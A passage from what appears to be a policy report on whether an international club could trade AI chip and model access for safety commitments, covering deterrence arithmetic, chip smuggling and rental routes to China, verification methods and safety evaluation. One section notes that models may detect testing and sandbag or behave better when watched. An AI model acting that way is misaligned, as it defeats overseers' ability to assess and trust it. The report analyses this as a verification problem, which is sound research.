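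Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation. No such law protects a chip club, and a country that lost its chip supply could retaliate by withholding something the club needed.

The climate model also suggests a limit to how much a club can demand. Requiring developers to test models before release is something like a $25 carbon price, a moderate demand that many countries might accept to avoid exclusion. Limiting the pace of AI development, which lowered the risk most in Gan's model, is closer to a $100 carbon price. Countries may therefore refuse the condition that would help most, even if they lose access to chips, unless that access is worth much more to outsiders than access to foreign markets is in the climate model.

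A carbon price is also a single number, which makes it easier to agree on. O'Keefe's club would share the benefits of AI among its members, and Nordhaus warns that such arrangements can collapse when members disagree over how to divide the gains. Suppose three countries gain 300 in total and divide it by majority vote. They might begin with 100 each, but two of them can then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can offer one of the others 120 to switch sides, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. Eichner and Pethig's finding that payments can make a threat work when it would otherwise fail suggests that sharing is sometimes worth the difficulty. A fixed rule agreed in advance would be safer than a division that members can renegotiate every year.

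In Nordhaus's climate model, damage rises steadily with emissions, while AI might cause a sudden catastrophe once someone crosses a dangerous threshold. Nordhaus did not model a threshold, but he suspects it would change the problem because several different combinations of countries could each cut emissions enough to stay below it. A club might then survive one country leaving, but not several joining and leaving. With AI, one developer could be enough to cause the catastrophe, in which case a club with 14 of 15 regions might be only slightly safer than no club.

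### How much cheating can a club deter?

A simple inequality brings together what a club needs in order to keep a member honest. The member complies if

*g* ≤ *p* × (1 − *s*) × *B* × *T*

Here *g* is what the country would gain by cheating, and *p* is the chance that the club catches it. *B* is the yearly value of the benefits the club supplies, *s* is the share of those benefits the country could get elsewhere, and *T* is the number of years the club would shut it out.

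Suppose a country gets chips and models worth $10 billion a year from the club, cheating has a 50% chance of being caught, and exclusion lasts three years. If the country could replace 40% of those benefits elsewhere, exclusion would cost it $6 billion a year, or $18 billion in all. The expected loss from cheating is half that, so the club deters the country from cheating if it would gain less than $9 billion. If the country could replace 80%, exclusion would cost it only $2 billion a year, and the club would deter cheating only for gains of less than $3 billion.

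| Chance of getting caught | Largest gain deterred if 40% is replaceable | Largest gain deterred if 80% is replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| 100% | $18 billion | $6 billion |

Better inspection cannot fully make up for a benefit that is easy to replace. If a country could replace 80% of the benefit, a club that caught every cheat would still deter less than one that caught half of them when only 40% was replaceable. To reach $9 billion in the 80% case with a 50% chance of detection, the club would have to keep the country out for nine years. The share a country could replace differs between chips and models, and open-weight models raise that share.

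Joining is a separate decision. A country outside the club loses (1 − *s*) × *B* every year with certainty, so it should join if the safety rules cost less than that, which is $6 billion a year in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Barrett argues that if a treaty gives countries enough reason to join, it needs nothing more to make them comply, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, and the treaty already deters countries from staying outside.

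That argument holds only if everyone can see the cheating. Suppose the country can replace 80% of the benefits and the rules cost it $1.5 billion a year. It joins, because staying out would cost $2 billion. But if it could ignore the rules for three years before facing a 50% chance of being caught, it would save $4.5 billion against an expected loss of $3 billion. An AI club could therefore have many members and little safety. This is less likely with a treaty on something visible from outside.

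### What the inequality leaves out

Several simplifications make the club look stronger than it would be. Governments usually care less about later losses. If a government discounts future losses by 10% a year and each year's loss arrives at the end of that year, the $9 billion falls to about $7.5 billion. The country would also look for new suppliers while it was shut out. If the replaceable share rose from 40% in the first year to 60% in the second and 80% in the third, the expected loss would be $6 billion. Members also might not carry out the punishment. If they carried it out only half the time, the original $9 billion would fall to $4.5 billion.

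False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a country that might lose its chips anyway has less reason to comply. But being exposed as a cheat could damage a government's reputation and make later agreements harder to get, which Barrett counts as a real punishment for breaking a treaty. A risk-averse government might comply even when cheating would benefit it on average, while a leader who is already losing might gamble on cheating.

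The largest omission is a government that thinks winning the AI race is worth almost anything. If it valued victory at $100 billion, three years of exclusion would cost it $30 billion, even if the club caught every cheat and the country could replace none of the benefits it lost. A government that expected to win might also expect its own AI to make foreign chips unnecessary, so it would treat nearly all the benefits as replaceable. Exclusion would then be most effective at restraining countries with little chance of winning.

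*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses AI competition as a game in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. If this game is played only once, everyone races. The paper also gives an exact condition under which developers who meet repeatedly can deter each other from racing by threatening to resume the race. Computer-checked proofs support both results. The analysis does not address false alarms or sanctions from outside the game, so it cannot settle whether withholding chips would work.

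Dasdan rates transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking relies on scores Dasdan assigned, and the proofs confirm only the arithmetic. It also depends on whether racing is a state's best choice regardless of what others do. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis described some arms races as situations where a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from others.

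If governments race mainly because they are afraid of falling behind, each would gain little by cheating once it could see that its rivals had stopped racing. A club would then need trustworthy inspections more than scarce chips to withhold. If at least one government wants to win whatever the others do, the others could detect its cheating through inspections, but they would still need a penalty large enough to stop it.

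## Which AI benefits can really be withheld?

How much of a lost benefit a country can replace varies greatly between chips, models, people and customers, and also from country to country. China has its own chip industry and leading AI companies, while most countries have neither.

### A chip supply chain with few suppliers

Making a leading AI chip depends on a handful of companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists them in a defence of the halt that Scher and colleagues proposed. US companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, and TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and feeds data to the processor. Belfield points out that many steps in the chain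 have only one to three companies, while each product that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Most countries therefore have few other suppliers to turn to. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, according to figures Gomes cites. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese providers have hardly any chips to spare for export. If the United States refused the imagined order for 100,000 chips, the buyer would have trouble filling it elsewhere.

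### How chips reach China anyway

China is the hardest case and the most studied. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers count the chips that arrived anyway in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the computing power in the country. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It started with indictments and news investigations, which point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply, including many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers that US prosecutors accuse employees of the manufacturer Supermicro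 of diverting. Epoch AI assumed that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, discounted for false or exaggerated allegations, and got around 530,000. For the second estimate, it counted sellers in China's grey market, multiplied by how much each one sells, and got around 700,000.

Those two figures are close, but they rely partly on the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs records are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, have also turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

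Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Tan explains that US law permitted this as of May 2026, even when the chips were inside the United States. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). That is equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, at roughly 2.5 H100s per B200.

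Nobody knows how much US compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure comes from reported deals, and the high one counts everything available to rent worldwide except the chips that leading US developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts rentals at about 1 million and China's compute from all sources at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for that total.

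| Source of Chinese companies' compute | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

Most of the reporting suggests that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian compute, data-centre staff describe a common compromise in which companies train their models abroad and run them at home.

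Rented chips are also the only item in the table that a supplier can take back. For about a year, some foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies apparently bought advanced chips without licences. One person in the supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). In 2026, US officials said the subsidiaries had needed licences all along, but they didn't require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

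Renting chips through the cloud is the largest gap in a ban on chip sales, but it would be the best way to supply compute under a safety agreement, because the supplier keeps the chips and can cut off a customer immediately. However, it is hard for the supplier to know who the customer is. Tan notes that a customer can hide behind shell companies and split a training run among several data centres.

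A US rule announced in November 2026 requires a licence for data centres anywhere that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Existing data centres get 90 days to obtain one, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Chinese companies had expected the rule, and four days before the announcement, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them trying to rent as much computing power as they could.

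### China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the difference in computing power is far larger: Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of American production.

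Even this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make that year, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Stopping the flow of memory into China may therefore restrict China more than catching another shipment of finished chips.

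A country that loses its supply of AI chips keeps the ones it has but falls behind quickly because everyone else keeps buying. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If China got no new chips and the world's stock also grew 2.5 times a year, China's share would fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Huawei's production and smuggling would slow that decline. If a safety agreement cut off a country's chips, the full effect would therefore probably take a year or more.

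Cutting off China would also expose the suppliers to retaliation, as well as lost sales. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. He also warns that the United States can use the threat to cut off cloud access only once, since China would respond by speeding up its own chip production.

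### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Withholding chips gives less leverage if developers can do more with the ones they have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models available. A regulator relying on that threshold, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, would have missed them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure seemed like "really bad news" for agreements based on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

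*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI ability on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, reaching a given ability takes about six times less training compute each year. That is twice the rate Scher and colleagues assumed. The table applies the sixfold rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, assuming that an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

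| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 |

On these assumptions, within two years a developer could train today's model on roughly as many chips as the November rule lets Chinese companies rent without a licence. In about two and a half years, the training run would fall below the 10²⁴ limit at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Even the 29,000 chips needed today are a small fraction of what smugglers have probably brought into China.

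The table may exaggerate how widely the savings apply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer with 140 chips therefore couldn't count on the full benefit of methods that a much larger company had discovered.

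Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can use the same methods in a training run ten times as large, try more experiments and serve more customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Feith argues that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI.

Both sides can be right, because compute strongly affects who leads but has less and less effect on who can eventually build a model of a given ability. Withholding chips could therefore keep the members of a safety agreement ahead for many years, but it would only delay others from building a model that could help make a biological weapon.

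### Hosted and downloadable models

Closing a customer's account cuts off access to a hosted model in minutes, but the customer may already have collected the model's answers to train a new model, a practice called distillation. Caijing reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's top model on a large scale and of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had nearly matched the best closed models overall and beaten them in some areas. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance and cooperation. If Kratsios was right, closing the account would have come too late, because Moonshot already had the answers.

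Open-weight models are the larger problem, since anyone can download one as a substitute for a closed model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year later, the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind. A country that loses access to closed models therefore loses a few months of progress. That could matter a great deal to an agency defending a power grid against hackers with newer models, but probably not to a ministry that wants help with paperwork.

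Controls on chips could reach people who run the largest open models, but not someone running a small one on a laptop. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025, and that free programs let people run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. But Kimi K3, a large open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

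### Researchers and engineers

In October 2022, the United States tried to withhold skilled workers from China's chip industry. A new rule required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if none of the equipment was American. For processors, it covered plants working at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and US toolmakers pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory, one of China's main memory producers. Americans who worked for Chinese chip companies had to leave their jobs or risk breaking US law.

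The rule took people away quickly, but its effect on production is hard to separate from the effect of the equipment controls that came with it. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now mass-produces chips on a 7-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei. Losing American help may have slowed SMIC, but it didn't stop SMIC from advancing beyond the level where the rule began to apply.

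Service engineers are also easier to withdraw than AI researchers. Their employers can call them home, and the machines they look after will still need maintenance. A researcher who changes jobs takes knowledge that her former employer can't take back. MIRI argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a few moving to a country outside an agreement would help that country disproportionately. It proposes that member countries forbid their citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, interview researchers to check compliance, and pay former AI developers to do safer work.

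That would do little about people from countries outside the agreement. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China, 42% worked in the United States and 28% worked in China, up from 11% three years earlier. If the United States refused to let Chinese researchers in, many would presumably work for Chinese companies instead, which would help the country it meant to penalise. China also tries to keep its researchers from leaving. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

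### Customers

A government can demand more for access to its market when the seller earns more there. Reliable figures for AI spending by country are scarce, but the size of each economy is a rough guide. In 2024 the United States produced about 26% of the world's output, and the European Union and China about 17% each.

Suppose 17% of a developer's sales are in the EU, and the EU demands safety work that would reduce the developer's services everywhere by 11.5%, the loss in Gan's model from shifting compute to safety research early on. If sales fell by the same percentage, the developer would lose less by complying than by leaving the EU. If the EU accounted for only 10% of its sales, it would lose less by leaving. Its departure would also hurt the EU, whose hospitals and companies would have to switch to another model.

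China has less power over the leading American developers than the size of its economy suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses without offering their models in China, so it can't threaten them with the loss of Chinese customers. So far, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

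A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips may turn down foreign ones, even when a safety agreement offers them as a reward. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, China limited imports itself, according to Epoch AI's smuggling study. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese suppliers taking 86%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That would leave about $9 billion for foreign companies.

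### Ranking the four

Compute is the easiest of the four to withhold effectively, followed by markets, models and talent.

| Rank | Benefit | What an excluded country or company could still get | How soon exclusion hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute | Smuggled chips, or Chinese chips in small numbers | At once for rented chips, a year or more for purchased ones |
| 2 | Markets | Customers everywhere else | As soon as sales stop |
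| 3 | Models | Open models a few months behind | Within minutes, but the loss is small |
| 4 | Talent | Its own researchers, and anyone willing to move | Days for service engineers, years for researchers |

Markets rank below compute because a developer shut out of the EU could still sell to the other five-sixths of the world economy, while a country that can't get Nvidia's chips has nowhere to buy enough comparable ones. Models could move above markets if open models fell two years behind hosted ones. Losing access to a hosted model would then hurt far more than it does now, and a few American companies would have more to withhold than the whole EU.

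## Can compliance be verified well enough to decide access?

A supplier that can withhold chips still has to decide who should get them. For the imagined order of 100,000 chips, officials would want to know physical facts, such as whether the chips are in the data centre the buyer named and whether anyone is using them for a large training run. They would also want to know whether the developers using the chips make safe models. Inspectors can establish some of the physical facts today and could probably establish most of the others after a few years of work, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe.

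### Where the chips are

The easiest time to start tracking a chip is when it leaves the factory. A registry, the first phase of Belfield's plan, could record each chip's buyer at that point and require later owners to report when they sell, move or scrap it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and judges that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

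A registry only lists where a chip should be. A server in a known place can check by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company isn't in Shanghai, but couldn't identify the building it is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that location checks will need chips that are better protected against tampering.

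Inspectors can also visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start doing this immediately, and US officials already visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods, including in China. But inspections take a lot of staff, and the host has to let the inspectors in.

None of these methods finds undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) expects finding them to be the first part of verification to fail, as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has found the buildings for only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and tax records could find more. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly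 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. In two years, about 810 H100s might be enough to train one of today's best models, and they would fit in an ordinary-looking building.

Undeclared chips are a much smaller problem in a country that has few chips. If a club records every chip from the first shipment, the buyer will have few undeclared ones. China and the United States already have millions of chips, some of them smuggled into China, so an agreement between the two would have to begin with a search for undeclared chips.

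### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the owner runs on them. The chip itself can provide some of the evidence. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key built in at the factory, checks at start-up that its basic software is genuine, and can produce a signed report of its state for an outsider to verify. In principle, a developer could use this process, called attestation, to prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular safety test.

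Nvidia designed the feature to protect cloud customers' data, not to catch an owner who cheats with a chip in his own building. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that it didn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run. A counter on the chip that reliably recorded total computation would help more, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips.

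Ansari argues that this hardware can deter a company without being impossible to defeat, as long as cheating costs more than complying. A government could afford to tamper with a few chips, but tampering with thousands would be impractical and would probably leave marks that inspectors could find. The more serious danger is that a government interferes with the chips before they leave the factory.

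Equipment outside the chip may be quicker to install. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests it might be designed, built and deployed after as little as several months of focused work. One version records all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how this could work without revealing the data. The inspectors' equipment converts the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and timestamps each one. The developer later has to show that the jobs it declared would have produced exactly that traffic.

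Inspectors could then check some of the declared jobs by running them again:

1. The developer declares each job and hands over hashes of the code, data and results.
2. Inspectors choose some jobs at random.
3. The developer sends the underlying files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the work and compare the results.
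5. The inspectors learn whether the declaration was true, but never see the files.

The number of jobs inspectors would have to repeat depends on the size of the training run they want to rule out. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year. Suppose the site divides its year into equal-sized jobs, disguises the forbidden run as some of them, and gets caught if inspectors repeat even one false job. If a share *q* of the jobs is false, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

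| Training run to rule out | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.79% | 377 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.079% | 3,778 |

Thirty-seven checks a year is manageable, but the halt that Scher and colleagues proposed, which bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, would require a hundred times as many at this one site. Better algorithms would also make smaller runs dangerous, so a safety agreement would gradually have to lower its threshold and require more checks.

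Less intrusive methods rely on signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a link to everything else that is fast enough to send out answers but too slow to coordinate a large training run. Ansari is more sceptical and cites research in which developers trained large models over links with a hundredth of the usual capacity. If those training methods keep improving, slow links will become less effective at preventing large training runs.

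People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. An engineer who has worked on a secret training run knows about it even if her employer hid the chips well. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for verifying many kinds of claim, and governments have used both before. Harack and colleagues wouldn't rely on these methods alone to verify an agreement, since people can lie or be too frightened to talk, but they like how quickly a country could set them up.

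Inspectors also have to make sure that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses. They can take a hash of the model's weights during the test and compare it with a hash from the running system. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

### What works now

The table relies mainly on Ansari's ratings, with Scher and Thiergart for re-running work, interviews and whistleblowers.

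| Method | What it can establish | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who should have each chip | Soon, with engineering work |
| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Soon, but better protection takes longer |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Now |
| Attestation by the chip | What software it ran | Limited forms now, but years for a treaty |
| Re-running declared work | Whether records of a job are true | Years, and it needs a trusted data centre |
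| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Now |

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for whole agreements. Countries could already verify a deal to share AI chips, if the supplier accepts some risk that the recipient will misuse them. They could not yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That estimate allows for fast-improving algorithms and for developers who spread their training over many small sites. It assumes that governments pay for the verification equipment and allow it to be installed.

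For the order of 100,000 chips, a condition about location is therefore practical now, while a ban on large training runs would depend at first on inspectors' access and the buyer's honesty. Ansari points out that chip registries and export controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may fade at about the time the better verification methods are ready.

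### Why safety is harder to check

Even if inspectors know which model a developer trained, when, and on how many chips, they still have to work out whether the model is dangerous. They can use four main kinds of evidence.

Capability evaluations measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If the novices with the model's help do much better, the model is dangerous. If they don't, the model may be harmless, or they may have asked it the wrong questions.

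Safeguard tests measure how often people can get a model to do things it should refuse. Their results depend heavily on how skilled the testers are and how long they try. Audits check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, but a count of them can be misleading, because a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If officials refused chips to the company with the most reports, companies would watch their models less closely.

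There is also no agreed pass mark. Some developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider intolerable without enough safeguards, but each company writes its own. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too young to verify many important properties of AI systems, even if inspectors could be sure they had the right model. In 2026 METR, which evaluates frontier models, described the capabilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

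A model may also notice that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems for checking models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the safety tests for an Anthropic model released in early 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts models' awareness of being tested among the most important safety issues. He agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for reaching it was "breaking down".

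If the questions on a safety test are public, a company can train its model to pass them without making it safer. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. Secrecy works well for research, but a government that loses its chip supply because of a secret test will want to see the questions.

### The perplexity proposal

A single number that every developer could measure the same way would avoid some of these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

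A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute because it still applies when a company finds a better way to train on text. The better method lowers the model's perplexity without using more chips, so a compute limit would not detect the improvement.

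Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not capture what the model gains from later reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's own scale of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

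Kaplan also warned that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

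Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare even if the companies are honest, because their models divide text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers a conversion. If models A and B split the same passage into *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ tokens, B's perplexity on A's terms is its own perplexity raised to the power *n*ᵦ/*n*ₐ. Suppose A uses 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while B uses 800 and has a perplexity of 12. B's perplexity converts to 12^0.8, or about 7.3, so B is better despite its higher original score. The conversion doesn't help if the companies use different passages. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training and data affect the scores.

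A better perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The first gets 90 right, giving the correct answer a 60% probability on those and 40% on the other ten, for a perplexity of 1.74. The second gets only 80 right, but it gives the correct answer a 90% probability on those and 40% on the other 20. Its perplexity is 1.31, which appears much better because lower perplexity is better.

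Mowshowitz still finds perplexity a useful measure, and Kaplan finds it useful as a research tool. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would be harder to get around, but each requires more judgment than perplexity does. The proposal was for companies that want to coordinate their pace of development. A company that would lose its chips by crossing the limit would have a much stronger reason to manipulate the number.

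### When most of the accused are innocent

Any test used to decide access will sometimes flag honest parties. Suppose a club monitors 100 sites, five of which are cheating, and its inspectors flag 90% of the cheating sites and 5% of the honest ones. On average, they flag 4.5 cheating sites and 4.75 honest ones, so only about 49% of the flagged sites are cheating.

With 19 honest sites for every cheating one, even inspectors who rarely flag an honest site will raise many false alarms. The fewer of a club's members cheat, the more likely it is that a flagged site is honest. If 20 of the 100 sites were cheating, 82% of those flagged would be guilty, but if only one were, 15% would be.

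False alarms also weaken the threat of exclusion. The earlier compliance test ignored them and compared the gain from cheating, *g*, with *p* × (1 − *s*) × *B* × *T*, the chance of getting caught times the cost of exclusion. Now let *f* be the chance that the club excludes an honest member by mistake. Being honest no longer makes a country safe, because it still expects to lose *f* times the cost of exclusion. Only the difference between the two chances gives it a reason to comply:

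*g* ≤ (*p* − *f*) × (1 − *s*) × *B* × *T*

The next table uses the earlier example in which exclusion costs a country $18 billion, and again assumes that 5% of members cheat. The error rates are illustrative.

| Rule for exclusion | Cheats excluded | Honest members excluded | Guilty share of those excluded | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90% | 5% | 49% | $15.3 billion |
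| One flag, with stricter inspectors | 95% | 20% | 20% | $13.5 billion |
| Two flags from independent checks | 81% | 0.25% | 94% | $14.5 billion |
| Failing a weak safety test | 40% | 30% | 7% | $1.8 billion |

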